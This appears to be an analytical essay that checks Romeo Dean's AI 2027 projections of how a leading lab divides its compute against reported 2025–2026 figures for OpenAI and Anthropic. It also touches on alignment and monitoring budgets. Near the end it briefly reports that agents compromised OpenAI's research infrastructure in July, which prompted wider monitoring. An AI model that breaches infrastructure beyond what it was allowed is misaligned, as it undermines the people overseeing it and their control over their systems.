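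Long reasoning could also make agents more expensive, but only if they use more compute for the same amount of work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from the extra compute that longer tasks naturally need. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens on a task that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to a person's stays the same. If it needs ten times as many tokens to do better on the same task, its relative cost goes up tenfold, and only this kind of increase would be a reason to raise Dean's 6%.

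A commenter on an online forum guessed that a company at this stage would spend at least five times as much on experiments as on inference, and perhaps far more if its models did not need long reasoning. Dean's ratio does not pass five until the last quarter of 2027. The commenter calculated that giving each researcher 2,000 chips, at $2 per chip per hour, would cost about $35 million a year per researcher, much more than running the models. This rough guess about costs does not show that 2,000 chips per researcher is the right number.

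Experiments that needed less compute would also shift the split towards agents. If small tests became a reliable guide to large models, the company could try the same number of ideas with fewer chips. Good ideas would then be scarcer relative to the capacity to test them, so running more agents would be more useful.

### How much of the research goes to alignment?

Dean projects that from 2026 on, alignment gets 3% of the compute for synthetic data, experiments and agents. That comes to 36,000 H100e in 2026 and about 280,000 at the end of 2027. The 2027 figure is more than OpenAI's average for all purposes in 2024. If alignment had the same mix of uses as the rest of this work, it would get 18,000 of the 600,000 agents and about 160,000 H100e for experiments. Work on making models more capable would get 32 times as much of each.

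Dean gives no reason for the 3%, or for the drop from 5% in 2024. The 3% leaves out some safety work. Dean allocates a separate 600,000 H100e to monitoring in late 2027, and any safety training during post-training would count under training runs.

Dean also doesn't say how large the "spike" in alignment's share would be in the slowdown ending, but each extra percentage point would move about 95,000 H100e from capabilities research to alignment. If he is right that experiments are the bottleneck, alignment researchers would need most of those chips for experiments too.

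## How does the projection compare with what labs did in 2025 and 2026?

Dean's estimate of how many chips the leading company would use was close to OpenAI's actual number for 2025 and looks close for 2026. His split of those chips matches the evidence less well, because serving customers took a larger share than he projected and training finished models apparently took a smaller one.

| | Dean, 2025 | Reported, 2025 | Dean, 2026 | Reported or expected, 2026 |
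|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | $12.5 billion | about $16 billion | $30 billion | $50 billion |
| Average compute in use (H100e) | 1M | about 1M | 4M | about 4M |
| Customers' share of compute | 30% | about 44% | 28% | about 40% |

### Spending and chips

The spending figures come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which cites press reports for 2025 and court testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier. These estimates imply an average of roughly 1 million for 2025, as Dean projected. Outside forecasts of OpenAI's electrical capacity suggest another fourfold increase in 2026, which would put the 2026 average near 4 million.

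Dean was about right on chips but too low on spending. His figures imply that the yearly cost of one H100e would fall from $12,500 in 2025 to $7,500 in 2026. OpenAI's spending works out to roughly $16,000 per H100e in 2025 and $12,500 in 2026. A chip shortage is probably part of the reason, since Epoch AI reports that hourly rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026.

OpenAI's share of the world's compute also grew at least as fast as Dean expected. He projected that the leading company's share would rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% at the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025, though its share of all chips sold by then was only about 8.5%. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

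Dean's colleagues came to a similar view of the totals in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They judged in February that compute growth was mostly on pace, while progress across all their numerical measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Seven of the 15 predictions they graded were about compute, but they did not discuss how companies divided it.

### Customers

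OpenAI reportedly spent about $9 billion of its $16 billion compute budget on research and development in 2025, leaving $7 billion, or 44%, for customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference for customers, a similar customer share of 40%. The Anthropic numbers are rougher because they rest on the company's own projections from December 2025 and on a reported profit margin.

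The 44% figure for the share of OpenAI's compute that serves customers may be too low, because it leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI thinks including them might add about 25% to OpenAI's compute. All of that would serve customers, so their share would rise to about 55%. It's unclear from Dean's categories whether those chips belong in the count.

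The figures for 2026 come from Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In an August interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*), he said leading labs had been using 50% of their compute for research, 10% for development and 40% for inference. He did not explain how he got these numbers.

Dylan Patel agrees with Dean that labs will give customers a shrinking share of their compute, though he calls this a minority view. By his estimate, a megawatt of compute costs a lab $10 million to $15 million a year and brings in $30 million to $40 million when it serves customers. As revenue per megawatt rises, a lab can fund more research while using fewer chips to serve customers. He thinks executives and boards will do this instead of paying dividends, because they expect better AI to be worth more than the profits they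 give up. Dean gave a similar reason for the fall in customers' share.

Dylan Patel believes the shift had already begun by the summer. His evidence is that Anthropic kept adding chips while its revenue grew more slowly than earlier in the year, when he says annualised revenue was rising by $25 billion a month. He reasons that if the new chips weren't earning money from customers, they must have gone to research.

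That is weak evidence for a shift in chips, because revenue growth also slows when rivals catch up or when a lab holds back its best model. He says elsewhere in the interview that labs were holding back models. The slowdown also may not have lasted. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which discusses the document Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) confirms that growth slowed in the third quarter but expects that it picked up again in the fourth.

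The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that investors would accept a lab moving more of its compute to training. He imagined a lab with 20 gigawatts at the end of 2027 that wants to raise training from 60% of its compute to 70%, an increase of 2 gigawatts. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion from customers, the lab would give up $200 billion of revenue, and shareholders who already thought it spent too much on training would object.

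Anthropic's shareholders may not be able to do much about it. Mowshowitz reports that a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely. He also describes using AI to improve AI as the core of the business plan in the filing, so investors have been told. Dwarkesh Patel's objection is stronger for a lab that needs to raise new money, since investors can refuse to provide it.

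### Research and training

Dylan Patel's figures differ most from Dean's on research. He defines research as testing new architectures, mixes of training data and settings, which is almost exactly how Dean defines research experiments. Dean projected that this work would use 6% of compute in 2026, while Dylan Patel puts its share at 50%.

Some of the gap must come from differences in the categories. Dylan Patel uses only three, so his 50% for research probably includes synthetic data and research agents, to which Dean gave 20% and 4%. Subtracting those leaves 26% for experiments, still more than four times Dean's figure. Some of Dean's 40% for training runs may also be trial runs that Dylan Patel would count as research. Dylan Patel's 10% for development is a sixth of his total for research and development, while Epoch AI estimated that final training runs made up a tenth of that total at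 OpenAI in 2024.

He says Anthropic pre-trained its Mythos model on less than 200 megawatts for about two months, at a time when it had far more capacity. If its total supply was 2 gigawatts, that run used under 2% of a year's compute. In Dean's table, pre-training takes 16% of all compute in 2026. Anthropic will have pre-trained other models too, but it would take many runs of that size to reach 16%.

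The Mythos run was also much smaller than the one Dean projected for 2026, when the scenario's company trains Agent-2 with about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 delivered about 900,000 H100e per gigawatt. At that efficiency and 35% utilisation, using 200 megawatts for two months comes to about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly what Dean estimated for GPT-4.5. Chips several times as efficient would raise the figure to somewhat over 10<sup>27</sup>.

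This fits the one doubt that the AI Futures Project raised about compute in February. Its best guess was that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, though it stressed how uncertain this was. It also noted that labs now update their models often, and that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably all built on the same base model. Dean expected the company to work this way in 2027, but only after it had finished one very large model, whereas labs seem to have started working this way without finishing such a model first.

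Dylan Patel says labs don't use all their chips for one training run because it is hard to coordinate many clusters or train across several sites, and because generating more attempts during reinforcement learning does not always improve the result. A lab with more chips than one run can use has to find other work for the rest, and experiments are an obvious choice. If he is right, experiments could take a large share of compute even without AI agents to design them.

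Dylan Patel and Dean disagree about the effect of automation. Dean projects that training runs will fall from 40% of compute to 20% as AI systems take over research. Patel expects research and training to become harder to tell apart, and thinks training's share may rise, partly because models might keep learning after release. If Patel is right, Dean's 35% for experiments in late 2027 could be too high, even though his 6% for 2026 looks too low.

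In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments after finding signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so the total barely changed. Researchers evidently had other work waiting for those chips, which is what we would expect if compute limits research.

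The episode also only partly fits Dean's idea that a company would hold back its best model to speed up its own research. OpenAI did hold Astra back that summer, but according to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the model was not widely used inside the company either.

### Agents

OpenAI has published more about its own use of agents than about any other part of its compute split. In its September report, OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of coding agents in mid-August at more than $600 a day, at the API prices it charges outside customers. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked.

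Coding-agent use at OpenAI has kept growing quickly. In October, Epoch AI's Emberson fitted a trend to researchers' usage, valued at API prices, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Median usage in October was $2,400 a day, four times the August figure, according to *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), The Rundown AI's summary of a second OpenAI report. Runtime had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. The figure for the heaviest users was $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

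Dean projects that research automation will take 4% of a leading lab's compute in 2026. For OpenAI, that would be $2 billion of its $50 billion, or about $5.5 million a day. If its research organisation had 1,000 people, they would have to use an average of $5,500 of compute each per day, or about $1,800 if it had 3,000. OpenAI's September report gives no headcount.

Those thresholds are based on what the compute costs labs, and API prices are higher. Dylan Patel's estimates of revenue and cost per megawatt suggest that labs charge about three times their compute cost. At API prices, the average per person would have to be roughly $16,500 a day with 1,000 people, or $5,500 with 3,000.

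The average in August was probably below both. It was at least $940, since a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 and another 40% used more than $600. Usage this uneven often follows a lognormal distribution, in which a few heavy users pull the average far above the median. A lognormal distribution fitted to OpenAI's two figures has an average of about $3,800. If the average then quadrupled along with the median, it was around $15,000 in October. At that level, the share going to agents would be close to Dean's 4% with 1,000 researchers and well above it with 3,000. The share for all of 2026 is likely below 4%, because the median researcher used agents only modestly in January.

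Each running agent seems to use much more compute than Dean assumed. In October, agents did 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher each day, equivalent to about two agents running around the clock. Half of the researchers used at least $2,400 a day, so the average was at least $1,200, or about $400 at cost. At OpenAI's 2026 spending per chip, that would pay for roughly 6 H100e per running agent, compared with 1.4 for each of the 300,000 copies in Dean's projection for early 2027. The in-house inference chip he assumes would explain some of the difference. If each agent used as much compute as OpenAI's appear to, Dean's 6% of compute could run far fewer than 300,000 agents.

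If usage kept doubling every month, it would soon exceed Dean's upper limit of 6%. If agents took 1% of OpenAI's compute in October, three more doublings would bring them to nearly 6% in January, even allowing for growth in its total compute. But usage measured at API prices also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model, and no use of compute can double every month for long. The trend shows how fast OpenAI's researchers adopted agents, but it is weak evidence of the share of compute that agents will eventually take.

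There is less evidence about experiments. OpenAI says that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data since January 2025. It links the rise to the use of its coding agents, but notes that its compute also grew a great deal. A count of experiments doesn't measure how many chips they used, and agents may be launching many small ones. The record fits Dean's expectation that agents will order more experiments, but it doesn't show that experiments' share of compute has risen.

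Monitoring may be growing too, since OpenAI extended the coverage of its monitoring systems after agents compromised its research infrastructure in July.

### When to test the 2027 columns

Dean's figures for 2027 depend on AI systems that outperform human engineers and then human researchers. If those systems arrive later than in the scenario, comparing his figures with labs' actual compute shares by calendar quarter would mainly test the scenario's dates. Comparing the shares once a lab has such systems would test his reasoning about how labs split their compute.

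The scenario's move from fully automated coding to superintelligence looks likely to come late. In its February review, the AI Futures Project calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff shifted the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The project brought its forecasts forward again in later timeline updates, and Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding is now around mid-2028.

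AI agents' capabilities in late 2026 still fit Dean's column for 2026. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks on inference systems, according to Udinmwen. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' research judgement. The success rates have at least doubled since March, although this may be partly because researchers got better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

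The speed of progress fits the same column. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. The exact match is partly luck, because the two numbers measure different things and, as The Rundown AI notes, METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment. Even the top of METR's range is well below the fourfold speed-up in Dean's column for the first quarter of 2027.

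A delay would also change the totals. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts at the end of that year as an example, which would be about 11 million H100e at 2025's efficiency and more with newer chips. That is not far from Dean's 15 million. A lab that automates coding in mid-2028 could therefore start with more compute than Dean's company has at the end of the process, instead of the 7 million H100e in his first-quarter column. It could run more agents and experiments at the same shares, and its best split might be different.

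The comparison may also require converting between Dean's 2025 categories and the ones he and Larsen proposed in 2026. The percentages in the 2026 proposal are illustrative and do not replace the forecast. The newer format counts reinforcement learning attempts as inference, so a lab that used its chips exactly as Dean projected would report less training and more inference in this format than his table shows.
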